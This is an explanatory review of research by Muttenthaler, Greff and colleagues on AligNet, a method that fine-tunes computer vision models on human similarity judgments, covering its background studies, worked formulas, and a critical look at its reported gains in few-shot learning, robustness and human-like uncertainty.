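# Klaus Greff and co-authors on human-aligned visual representations as a route to robust AI

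## The claim and the research behind it

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) argues that computer vision models, the AI systems that classify and search images, arrange images differently from people and become more robust when their arrangement is closer to the human one. Klaus Greff, a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind, is the second of the paper's nine authors. *Nature* published it on 12 November 2025.

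Current models differ from people mostly in how they represent broad categories. They capture fine distinctions well, and the similarities they assign to different dog breeds roughly match the ones people perceive. They are much less systematic in capturing the link between dogs and fish, which are both animals but look nothing alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that this gap "likely contributes" to two known weaknesses. Accuracy often falls sharply under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from its training images, and models are often very confident in wrong answers. The researchers propose supplying the missing structure from human similarity judgments, through a fine-tuning method called AligNet, and report better accuracy and robustness afterwards. The word "likely" is appropriate because extra training can help a model for other reasons, so the gains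 are more direct evidence that the method works than that the gap contributes to the weaknesses.

Lampinen and Greff (2025) put the same claim to general readers in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a post on DeepMind's site dated 11 November. They write that a system that can identify hundreds of car models may still fail to capture what a car has in common with an airplane. Their main example uses pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as texture and background colour. The models' answer counts as an error only because people agree on the starfish. Human answers vary for lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, so a model's choice among those three proves little about whether it matches human judgment.

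According to a statement in the preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler initiated and led the project and had a major role in every part. Greff, Klaus-Robert Müller and Thomas Unterthiner helped lead it. Greff had "a critical role in major parts", such as running experiments and creating figures, and is also listed under the original draft, conceptualization, formal analysis and software. The paper's views therefore belong to all nine authors, while Greff and Andrew Lampinen speak for the work more personally in the post. The Max Planck Society's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), quotes four of Greff's co-authors but not Greff.

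Greff's earlier research, on networks that represent a scene as separate objects, started from the same concern that neural networks generalize poorly. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) attributed this to the networks' inability to bind scattered information into objects in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. Michael Mozer, later a co-author of the *Nature* paper, was on the committee for Greff's doctoral thesis on the subject, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks* (2022).

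### Representations and how to compare them

A vision model turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the image's representation. In ViT-B, the model size that the *Nature* paper mostly uses, the list has 768 entries. They work like coordinates, making each image a point in a 768-dimensional space where images that the model treats as similar lie close together. Two images of sheep should be much closer to each other than an image of a sheep is to one of a cake.

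Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, here a model and people, treat the same things as similar. It differs from value alignment, which is how well an AI system's aims and conduct match what people want. A program that sorts holiday photographs could have perfect representational alignment while hardly raising the question of value alignment.

Researchers infer human representations from behaviour because they cannot read them directly, as they can a model's vectors. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images, called a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two. If the images show a fox, a cat and a starfish, picking the starfish implies that the fox and the cat are the most similar pair. Unlike a rating scale, the task does not require participants to agree on what "seven out of ten" means. To get a model's answer, researchers compute the similarity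 of each pair from the model's vectors and pick the image outside the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's answer matches the human one. Random guessing matches on about a third of them.

The same similarities give probabilities. For images i, j and k, with S for the similarity of a pair:

p(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

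Suppose a model has a similarity of 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for cat and starfish (these numbers are invented). The formula gives fox and starfish a probability of 0.67, which leaves the cat as the odd one out. Fox and cat, the pair humans choose, gets only 0.24. Aligning the model means changing its representations to raise the probability of the human choice across many triplets at once.

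In representational similarity analysis, researchers build a table of how similar people find every pair of images in a set, for instance by having participants arrange the pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. They build a second table for the same pairs from the model's vectors, then correlate the two. One set often used in this research has 118 images, so each table holds 6,903 distinct pairs. The usual measure is the Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities. It is 1 if both tables rank the pairs identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The method needs only these two tables, so it can compare a network with a person even if they have nothing else in common.

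### What earlier studies left unsettled

In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (November 2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that better image classifiers do not, on the whole, have more human-like representations. The correlation was 0.099 between models' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and their odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, a public dataset of human choices about images of 1,854 objects. Models with the same architecture differed substantially in how well they matched people if their training objectives differed. Models with the same objective scored about alike across architectures, even when their ImageNet accuracies were far apart. Model size made no difference, but training data mattered, and models trained on pairs of images and text, or on very large and varied collections, came closest to people.

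The team also tried to improve the match by fitting a linear transformation, a matrix that stretches and rotates the whole space, to some of the human choices. They tested it on held-out objects. Alignment rose substantially, but all the image-text models ended between 60 and 61.5 percent, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The best achievable score is only about 67 percent, because people disagree with one another. Even so, Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data of the same kind would not close the gap, and that training might need some additional form of supervision. They left open whether closing it would improve a model, and the near-zero correlation with ImageNet accuracy was not encouraging.

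Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, took up that question in January 2023. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples. Their theory has a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" If the student's representations disagree with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions, the exchange resembles a noisy line that flips a fraction ε of the bits it carries. The capacity of that line is

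C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With 10 percent disagreement the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one, and with 30 percent more than eight times as many. At 50 percent no number is enough. Past that point things improve again, because a student who knows that most answers arrive reversed can simply turn them round. So the theory predicts a U: high and low alignment should both help few-shot learning, and middling alignment should hurt it.

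To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. They found the U-shaped relationship, even after correcting for ImageNet accuracy. They also examined robustness using ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. On one of the study's three alignment measures, the five most aligned models classified 59.9 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 10.3 percent for the five nearest the average and 30.9 percent for the five least aligned. Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories gave the same ordering, at 48.1, 26.9 and 38.1 percent. They concluded that alignment with humans is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for using limited data well, being robust and generalizing.

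I would put less weight on "sufficient" than they do.

"Sufficient" is a strong word for this evidence. Across all 491 models, alignment accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in one-shot learning, and its correlations with robustness ran from 0.11 to 0.24. The link to few-shot learning was weaker on pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to score alignment. Nobody had tested the effect of changing a model's alignment, and some training choices, such as pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, seemed to raise both alignment and few-shot performance. The low end of the U is also less certain than the theory makes it look, because a student gains from reversing the answers only if it disagrees with the teacher more than half the time, and a model with low alignment need not disagree that often.

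*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, June 2023) begins by explaining why ordinary training leaves the broad structure of a model's representations to chance. A classifier has to separate its 1,000 categories from one another, but nothing in its training objective directly pulls tabby cats towards other cats and away from raccoons. Similarly, when a model trains on image-text pairs, the exact position of a cluster of images hardly affects the training score once the cluster is far enough from everything else.

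The team first did the obvious thing and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices with no protection for the existing representation. This "naive" version matched people much better and did serious damage. THINGS triplets combine objects at random, so the human choices turn mostly on broad categories and carry little information about how to tell one breed of dog from another. The team's second version, gLocal, adds a penalty that grows as each image's similarities to other images drift from their original values. For one version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model, the results were these:

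| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Rank correlation with human similarities (one dataset) | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy with five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The naive and gLocal versions score almost the same on both measures of human alignment but differ by 22 points on few-shot learning, so a high alignment score does not guarantee a useful representation.

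gLocal improves on the original model by about two points on average, with the largest gains on tests of broad categories, as the diagnosis would lead one to expect. On Entity-13, which tests whether a model can recognize unfamiliar members of broad categories, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. On the most fine-grained tests, two of the four CLIP models lost up to about a point. Models trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad-category tests but hardly at all on the other few-shot tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjectured that the transformation works only if a representation already contains the concepts people use. Retraining the whole model might help more, but Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models fine-tuned directly on THINGS immediately overfit its few images and lose many of their earlier skills. AligNet is an attempt to get around this shortage of human data.

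Greff also co-wrote, with 32 others, a survey that gives this research a common vocabulary. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) sorts studies in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning by three objectives. Measuring alignment means determining how similar two systems' representations are, as when neuroscientists compared the visual cortex of monkeys and humans using electrode recordings and brain scans. Bridging brings two sets of representations into a shared space, for example so that a program can match pictures with captions. Increasing alignment means changing at least one system to make it more like the other, either to get a better model of human vision or to improve performance. The *Nature* paper tries to increase alignment for both reasons. The survey cites the U-shaped result as a case where higher alignment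 does not improve performance, and it lists as an open problem whether aligning representations will help to align behaviour.

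## How AligNet teaches a vision model human similarity judgments

THINGS contains 4.7 million human choices but only one image of each of its 1,854 objects, so models trained directly on it tend to overfit. In the supplement to the preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the team reports fine-tuning two models, DINOv1 and a mid-sized SigLIP, on the THINGS choices under many different settings, and then measuring their 1-shot accuracy on ImageNet. This is how well a simple classifier does after one labelled example per category. In almost every run, accuracy was lower than the original model's. The fine-tuned models also matched people's choices on THINGS itself less often than AligNet models do.

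AligNet uses human similarity judgments to adjust one model, the teacher. The teacher labels a much larger set of images, and other models, the students, learn from its labels.

### Fitting the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which learned from images paired with text and represents each image as 1,152 numbers. The team freezes the model, so that it cannot lose what it already knows, and fits an affine transformation to its output:

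x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the original vector, W is a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix and b is a fixed shift. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their transformed vectors.

The simplest way to fit W and b is to raise the probability of the answer each participant gave, which the team calls hard alignment. But a single recorded answer doesn't show whether nearly everyone would have given it or people would have split three ways. Ordinary models don't help distinguish these cases. In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues found no model whose uncertainty across the THINGS triplets correlated strongly with an estimate of human uncertainty.

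That estimate came from a statistical model of the human choices. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, describe a Bayesian method that gives every object a short list of non-negative numbers, together with a measure of how uncertain each number is. To estimate how people would divide over a triplet, the AligNet team draws 50 versions of these numbers at random, works out the choice probabilities under each version and averages them. The resulting probabilities, p, are the "soft" targets. If q stands for the teacher's own probabilities, the quantity to minimize is

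average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. I is the identity matrix, and w̄ is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. If W were equal to w̄I, it would scale the whole space evenly and leave each image's neighbours unchanged, so the penalty applies only to changes that could alter them. It serves the same purpose as gLocal's penalty but needs no extra set of images.

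Fitting raises the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.24 to 61.7 percent. The human agreement score, which is how often one person's choice matches the others', is 66.67 percent.

### Labelling ten million triplets

The team then runs the 1,281,167 ImageNet training images through the adjusted teacher and sorts the resulting vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. To build a triplet, they draw two images at random from one cluster and a third from another. The label consists of the teacher's similarity scores for the three possible pairs, so it records how similar each pair is as well as which pair is most similar.

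ImageNet allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ triplets, and the team used ten million because adding more brought no benefit on later tasks. How they chose the triplets mattered more than how many they used. With 1,000 categories, three images drawn at random nearly always come from three different categories, and student models trained on such triplets did consistently worse. Drawing two images from the same ImageNet category and one from another worked as well as using clusters, but it requires labelled images.

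It is less clear that the small number of images in THINGS causes direct fine-tuning to fail. AligNet kept most of its benefit when the team cut the number of ImageNet images a hundredfold, to roughly 13,000, which is still seven times as many as THINGS has. The direct fine-tuning runs also used random triplets and hard choices, and the researchers name both as possible reasons for the difference.

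### Training the students

The students are all vision transformers, the architecture behind most large vision models, but they had been trained in different ways. Three sizes of ViT had been trained to classify ImageNet images, CapPa to write captions, and SigLIP to match images with text, while DINOv1 and DINOv2 had been trained on images without labels. Unlike the teacher, the students have all their weights updated, so training can change how they process an image from the first layer on.

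*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* gives their objective as

average over triplets of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ†‖²

This time p comes from the teacher and q from the student. The penalty grows with the distance between the student's original weights, θ*, and its current ones, θ†, which helps prevent training from erasing earlier skills. Before turning similarities into probabilities, the method divides them by a number called the temperature, which is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

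Take the fox, the cat and the starfish again, with invented similarities:

| Pair | Teacher similarity | Teacher probability | Student similarity | Student probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 2.0 | 0.71 | 120 | 0.28 |
| Fox and starfish | 0.5 | 0.16 | 180 | 0.51 |
| Cat and starfish | 0.3 | 0.13 | 90 | 0.21 |

The student rates the fox and the starfish as the closest pair, which makes the cat its odd one out. At a temperature of 1, its lead of 60 points would have given that pair practically all of the probability. The loss on this triplet, leaving out the penalty, is

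0.71 ln(0.71/0.28) + 0.16 ln(0.16/0.51) + 0.13 ln(0.13/0.21) ≈ 0.41

The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's similarities is (q − p)/100. It is negative for fox and cat, so training raises their similarity. It is positive for the other two pairs, so training lowers their similarities, most strongly for fox and starfish. Once fox and cat are the closest pair, the student's odd one out is the starfish, as it is for most people.

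On THINGS, the seven students scored 59 to 63 percent, up from 35 to 51 percent beforehand. SigLIP scored 62.54 percent, slightly higher than its teacher. The students also came closer to judgments that people had made in other ways. On one set of picture arrangements, every student's rank correlation with human judgments rose to about 0.75, from a range of 0.04 to 0.49.

### Agreement with people on Levels

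THINGS triplets mostly test broad distinctions, so the team collected a second dataset, Levels, to cover fine ones as well. For Levels, 473 people recruited online each judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has so many dog breeds and bird species that random sampling would have filled the dataset with them, so the team grouped the categories into 717 broader classes and sampled evenly from those.

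The three types of triplet are coarse-grained, with images from three different categories; fine-grained, with three images from the same category; and class-boundary, with two images from one category and one from another. The instructions allowed participants to judge by meaning or by appearance. Five people saw each triplet, and a model scores a point when its choice matches the majority.

Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, an early report on the data, found that people agree most on class-boundary triplets. They suggest that on the other two types, where no image obviously stands apart, people may each follow a strategy of their own. These are the scores, in percent, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison:

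| Triplet type | Human agreement | Students before | Students after | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.92 | 36.09–57.38 | 65.70–68.56 | 61.3 |
| Fine-grained | 65.92 | 46.04–62.92 | 58.93–62.92 | 61.3 |
| Class-boundary | 89.21 | 70.37–93.67 | 93.09–94.24 | 89.9 |

The ranges follow the *Nature* text except for the best class-boundary score after training, where the table uses 94.24 from the supplement. *Nature* prints 93.24 for this score, which belongs to the largest ViT, but also reports that the model improved by 0.62 percent on its original 93.67, which gives about 94.24.

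The coarse-grained scores rose most, as the researchers had predicted. DINOv1 already had the best score on fine-grained triplets, 62.92, and its score did not change. The other students improved on these triplets, which surprised the researchers. They guess that the human judgments supply the broad structure while the teacher's own representations supply the detail.

How much human judgments contribute to AligNet's improvement depends heavily on the student model. To isolate their effect, the team built UnaligNet, which repeats the procedure with a teacher that was never fitted to THINGS. The smallest ViT went from 40.08 to 58.82 percent on coarse-grained triplets with UnaligNet and to 67.09 with AligNet, so about two thirds of its gain came from imitating a stronger model. DINOv2 originally scored 57.38 percent, and UnaligNet lowered that to 49.37 while AligNet raised it to 68.56.

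The photographs in Levels also come from ImageNet, the source of the training triplets, so Levels tests agreement with new human answers more than performance on unfamiliar kinds of images.

### How a model can beat the human agreement score

The students score higher than people do on two of the three triplet types because the two scores measure agreement with people slightly differently. The human score measures how often each participant's choice matches the majority of the other four, while the model's score measures how often its choice matches the majority of all five.

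Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 percent of people would pick the starfish in some triplet and 15 percent would pick each of the other two images. A model that always picks the starfish will match the majority of five participants about 89 percent of the time, if ties count as half. A random participant will match the majority of the other four only about 62 percent of the time. The model scores higher because it always gives the popular answer, while individual participants sometimes give another one.

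So a coarse-grained score of 68 percent means that the model predicts the majority's choice better than a typical participant does. It does not mean that the model is a better judge of similarity, since a participant who sides with the minority may have a perfectly good reason. (The majority is not always one of five, either. The processed data files that accompany Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, in *The Levels Dataset*, include triplets with only four responses.)

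### Language models on the same test

In 2025 the team tested two models trained on text as well as images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels by showing them three images at a time and asking which was least similar to the others. Such models might already have the missing structure, because language describes much of what people know about categories. The stronger model, 2.5 Pro, did better on coarse-grained triplets than any student model did before AligNet, but worse than all of them did afterwards.

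Greff and co-authors conclude in *Nature* that the Gemini models "substantially underperform" the AligNet ones. That is fair for coarse-grained triplets, where Gemini 2.5 Pro trails by four to seven points. But on fine-grained triplets it scores 61.3 percent, higher than five of the seven student models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and the newer evidence comes from different tests. *CogGym* (2026), a set of tasks for comparing human and machine cognition, scores models by how much of the variation in average human responses they account for. On its image tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.47 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.45, against a human reference of 0.95. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn their input into vectors much as the students do. Multimodal models agreed with human comparisons 52 to 57 percent of the time, and text-only models did so 57 to 69 percent of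 the time. Newer models evidently still differ from people, but neither benchmark shows how they would do on Levels.

### How the categories move

The team measured how AligNet training changed the distances between ImageNet images inside a model. They compared pairs at four levels of the category hierarchy, which Lampinen and Greff illustrate with golden retrievers, poodles, owls and trucks. The changes below are for the mid-sized ViT, in standard deviations, and come from the regressions in the preprint's supplement. A negative number means the images moved closer together relative to other pairs.

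| Relation between the two images | Example | AligNet | UnaligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same basic category | Poodle and golden retriever | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same broad category | Owl and poodle | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Different broad categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 | −0.10 |

AligNet training moves the representations of two images closer together the more closely the images are related. In the original ViT, pictures of lizards lay near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After training, they lay near other animals. The student models also became much more similar to one another, and their later layers changed more than their earlier ones.

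Lampinen and Greff point out that the students received no explicit supervision on this hierarchy. Training still favoured it, because two images in each triplet came from the same cluster and the teacher's labels also reflected broad categories. UnaligNet is the more informative comparison because its triplets also came from clusters. It brought owls and poodles together about as much as AligNet did, but pushed two golden retrievers apart.

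When the team looked at the image pairs on which the two versions differed most, UnaligNet seemed to separate images by superficial features such as colour or style. It could place two photographs of the same kind of object far apart because one was in black and white.

They checked this impression with 49 people recruited online. Within each ImageNet category, they found the pair of images that AligNet rated much more similar than UnaligNet did, and the pair for which the reverse was true. They kept the 100 pairs with the largest disagreements in each direction. Participants rated how similar the images in each pair were in content, from 1 to 5.

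All 49 participants gave higher ratings, on average, to the pairs that AligNet had placed closer together. Across the 200 pairs, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.641 with AligNet's similarities and −0.122 with UnaligNet's, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because the team chose pairs on which the two versions disagreed extremely. The instructions told participants to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment supports AligNet as a measure of similarity in meaning but does not show which version better matches what people notice at first glance.

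## What the experiments show about few-shot learning, distribution shift and uncertainty

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report that AligNet training helps models learn new categories from a few examples, perform better under distribution shift, and become uncertain about the same comparisons as people. The human judgments clearly matter for uncertainty and add a little to few-shot learning. Their effect under distribution shift is harder to judge because the team did not test it separately.

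### Few-shot learning

The few-shot tests use linear probes. The team freezes a model's weights, trains a simple classifier on its representations using one or ten labelled images per category, and measures accuracy on the full test set. Some datasets, such as ImageNet and Places365, cover a wide range of objects or scenes. Others require fine distinctions between bird species, car models, flowers, or breeds of cat and dog.

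*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* reports that, with one example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and that the overall improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.05). DINOv2's accuracy on Pets, the set of cat and dog breeds, rose 2.7-fold. Its original accuracy must therefore have been about 37 percent or less, which left plenty of room to improve.

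The published error bars reflect only the number of test images. For UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs with 1,050 test images, they are about 3 percentage points either way at 50 percent accuracy. They don't include the variation from which photograph is chosen as the single example, which can matter a great deal in one-shot learning.

DINOv1 and the ViT-B classifier had already been trained on ImageNet but still improved at one-shot ImageNet classification, so seeing more ImageNet photographs does not explain the whole gain. The team concludes that the teacher's labels must have helped too. But those labels reflect both human judgments and the knowledge of a strong image-text model, and only the comparison with UnaligNet can separate the effects of the two.

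In that comparison, AligNet had higher one-shot accuracy than UnaligNet in 80 of 110 model-dataset combinations. The difference was significant (p < 0.01) but much smaller than the difference between AligNet and the original models. In the supplement to the preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the team attributes the few-shot gains "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method. The team gives no average for the difference between AligNet and UnaligNet, only a plot in which most points lie slightly above the line of equal performance.

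Sucholutsky and Griffiths linked alignment to few-shot learning across existing models, but they lacked an experiment that changed how closely a model matches people and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Comparing AligNet with UnaligNet models does this. AligNet models match people much better, so if alignment were the main cause of good few-shot learning, their one-shot accuracy should have been much higher too.

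The choice of triplets apparently matters more than the human judgments do, since random triplets made one-shot accuracy substantially worse.

Larger models gained more. With ten examples per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the smallest ViT (22 million parameters), 6.3 for the middle one (87 million) and 8.3 for the largest (305 million). The researchers suggest that a bigger model can absorb the new broad structure more easily. But all three had been trained only to classify ImageNet images, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of model. Among image-text models, starting performance seems to matter more than size. CLIP generally gained more than SigLIP, which was stronger to begin with, and SigLIP2, the strongest at the start, gained least.

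The *Nature* paper also mentions "complementary benefits" from combining AligNet with other few-shot methods. The supplement supports this with an inference rather than an experiment. Tip-Adapter combines an image-text model's predictions with a store of labelled examples. The team's earlier gLocal transformation improved Tip-Adapter's results on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images, by between 6 and 19 percent. Because AligNet models match human judgments better than linearly transformed models do, the researchers expect them to help as well. That is plausible, but the naive transformation in the gLocal study improved alignment and still hurt few-shot learning.

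### New members of familiar categories

The four BREEDS benchmarks test one kind of distribution shift, in which the training and test images show different subtypes of the same category. For example, a probe might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. Entity-13 and Entity-30 cover a wide range of things, while Living-17 covers only living things and Nonliving-26 only nonliving ones.

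Every model improved on all four benchmarks after AligNet training, and the weakest ones generally improved most. Of the three ViTs, the smallest did best and the largest did worst before training, but this order was reversed afterwards.

The team also trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone. This model matched the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30 and came slightly behind them on the other two BREEDS benchmarks. On one-shot ImageNet classification, it reached about 27 percent, against 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size. Training on AligNet alone therefore gives a model nearly everything it needs for BREEDS, but much less of what it needs to tell a thousand categories apart.

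The researchers find "suggestive evidence" in these results that the human judgments matter more here than the teacher model. They point out that the teacher, SigLIP-So400m, also improved when they fine-tuned it on AligNet, although it had produced the labels. Some students outperformed the teacher on Entity-30. If AligNet only passed on the teacher's original knowledge, fine-tuning on it should not have improved the teacher. The labels differ from the teacher's original similarities because of the transformation fitted to human choices, so the human data is a natural explanation for the improvement.

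But fine-tuning also updated all of the teacher's weights on ImageNet photographs and repeatedly presented the teacher with pairs from the same cluster. UnaligNet training does both without any human judgments, so testing the resulting model on BREEDS would show how much these two changes contribute. Neither the preprint nor the main text in *Nature* reports such a test. The success of the model trained from scratch does not show this either, because that model learned from the teacher's knowledge and the human judgments together.

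BREEDS also tests something unusually close to what AligNet teaches. Its categories come from ImageNet's hierarchy, and AligNet training pulls together images from the same broad ImageNet category. If the model already places poodles near Dalmatians, a probe trained to recognize dogs from images of Dalmatians can more easily classify poodles as dogs.

The models may already have seen the test photographs in training. The error bars for Entity-13 in the *Nature* paper are based on 167,592 images, but ImageNet has only 50,000 labelled validation images. If 167,592 is the size of the test set, most of it must come from the ImageNet training set, which also supplied the AligNet triplets. Familiarity with the photographs can't fully explain the gains, since the ViT-B classifier had already trained on ImageNet with labels and still improved greatly. But it does make BREEDS a weak test of how AligNet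 models handle images from a new source.

gLocal provides better support for the researchers' interpretation, because it raised a CLIP model's accuracy on Entity-13 without a stronger model to copy. Human judgments can evidently help with this kind of distribution shift, but it is still unknown how much of AligNet's larger change they account for.

### Harder versions of ImageNet

The team also trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on several variations of it. Averaged over all models and test sets, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. The average gains on individual sets were:

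| Test set | What it contains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ReaL | The original test images with corrected labels | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that models tend to misclassify | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions of objects | 1.4 |

The largest gain on ImageNet-A was 9.5 points. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and for SigLIP2 the effect across these test sets was "negligible or even detrimental". SigLIP2, from February 2025, was the newest student in the study, so people who start from a strong current model may not get the average gain.

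The researchers think that AligNet gives models clearer concepts but does not help when noise or an artistic style causes the mistake. A separate test fits this account. They compared the models with human judgments about small, distorted image patches. These judgments depend on low-level appearance, and AligNet changed the models' agreement with them very little. Most models improved slightly, while DINOv1 got worse on one of the test's two parts.

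*Nature* describes the robustness gains as comparable to those of state-of-the-art methods designed for the purpose. The comparison behind this claim sets the team's results beside figures from a survey by Liu and colleagues. All the models are about the size of ViT-B, and the numbers are percentages:

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (survey) | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
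| Adversarial training (survey) | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Masked autoencoder (survey) | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP (survey) | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Standard, then AligNet | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

The claim is reasonable only for adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed images, and even there the results are mixed. AligNet scores higher on ImageNet-A and lower on ImageNet-R. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scores far higher on ImageNet-A than the standard model with AligNet.

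The ImageNet-C column is another reason to doubt the whole comparison. The standard model with AligNet scores 38 points higher there than the survey's standard model, but the average gain on that set in the team's own before-and-after tests was 1.8 points. The two groups must have used different models or measured accuracy differently, so the before-and-after tests are a better measure of what AligNet adds.

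None of these tests shows whether AligNet protects a model from an attacker. *Nature* calls the photographs in ImageNet-A "adversarial", but nobody has altered them. In a deliberate attack, someone calculates small changes to an image that will make a particular model misclassify it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses AutoAttack, a collection of such attacks, to study whether models that resemble people more closely are harder to fool, but the AligNet team reports no equivalent test.

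A model can also resist attack without categorizing images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four models with people on images optimized using pairs of those models. The models used to make an image agreed with people about its category at close to the chance rate. The other models did better than chance but agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

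### Human-like uncertainty is not calibration

To measure a model's uncertainty about a triplet, the team computes the entropy of the three probabilities that the model assigns to the possible closest pairs:

H = −Σ p log p

High entropy means that the model gives no option a clearly higher probability than the others. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while three equal probabilities give the maximum of 1.10.

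The team uses response time as a proxy for people's uncertainty. Participants in the Levels study took a median of 2.04 seconds on class-boundary triplets, 3.07 on fine-grained ones and 3.25 on coarse-grained ones. Within each type, they also tended to take longer on triplets they disagreed about more, but the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so response time reflects disagreement only loosely.

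Before AligNet training, model entropy had almost no relation to response time on coarse-grained triplets, with rank correlations from −0.014 to 0.184. After training, the correlations were 0.479 to 0.506 according to the *Nature* paper, but close to 0.4 according to the text of the preprint's supplement, where the class-boundary correlations are close to 0.5. The range in *Nature* may therefore belong to the class-boundary triplets, but the improvement on coarse-grained triplets is large on either figure.

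The human judgments made a clear difference, as AligNet produced a significantly stronger correlation than UnaligNet for every model and every type of triplet. UnaligNet even weakened DINOv2's correlation on all three types. AligNet's advantage is to be expected, because the teacher's soft targets reflect how people would divide over each triplet. But those targets came from THINGS, while the response times came from other people looking at other photographs, so the students had learned something that applies to new people and photographs.

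Lampinen and Greff describe the result as "a form of 'human-like' uncertainty", which is accurate, although "strongly correlated" is generous for a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* goes further, reporting that the models "estimated their own uncertainty more realistically". That sounds like calibration, a different property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct.

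A model can hesitate exactly where people do and still be badly overconfident. Suppose it classifies equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, with these invented results:

| | Easy photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human response time | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Model's confidence | 99% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The model is less confident about the photographs that slow people down, so its uncertainty ranks the photographs in the same order as theirs. But its confidence is 9 points too high on the easy photographs and 30 points too high on the hard ones, an average error of 19.5 points. A rank correlation doesn't measure this overconfidence because it depends only on the order. Someone could use the model to decide which photographs a person should check first, but would be wrong to expect nine out of ten of its answers on the hard ones to be correct.

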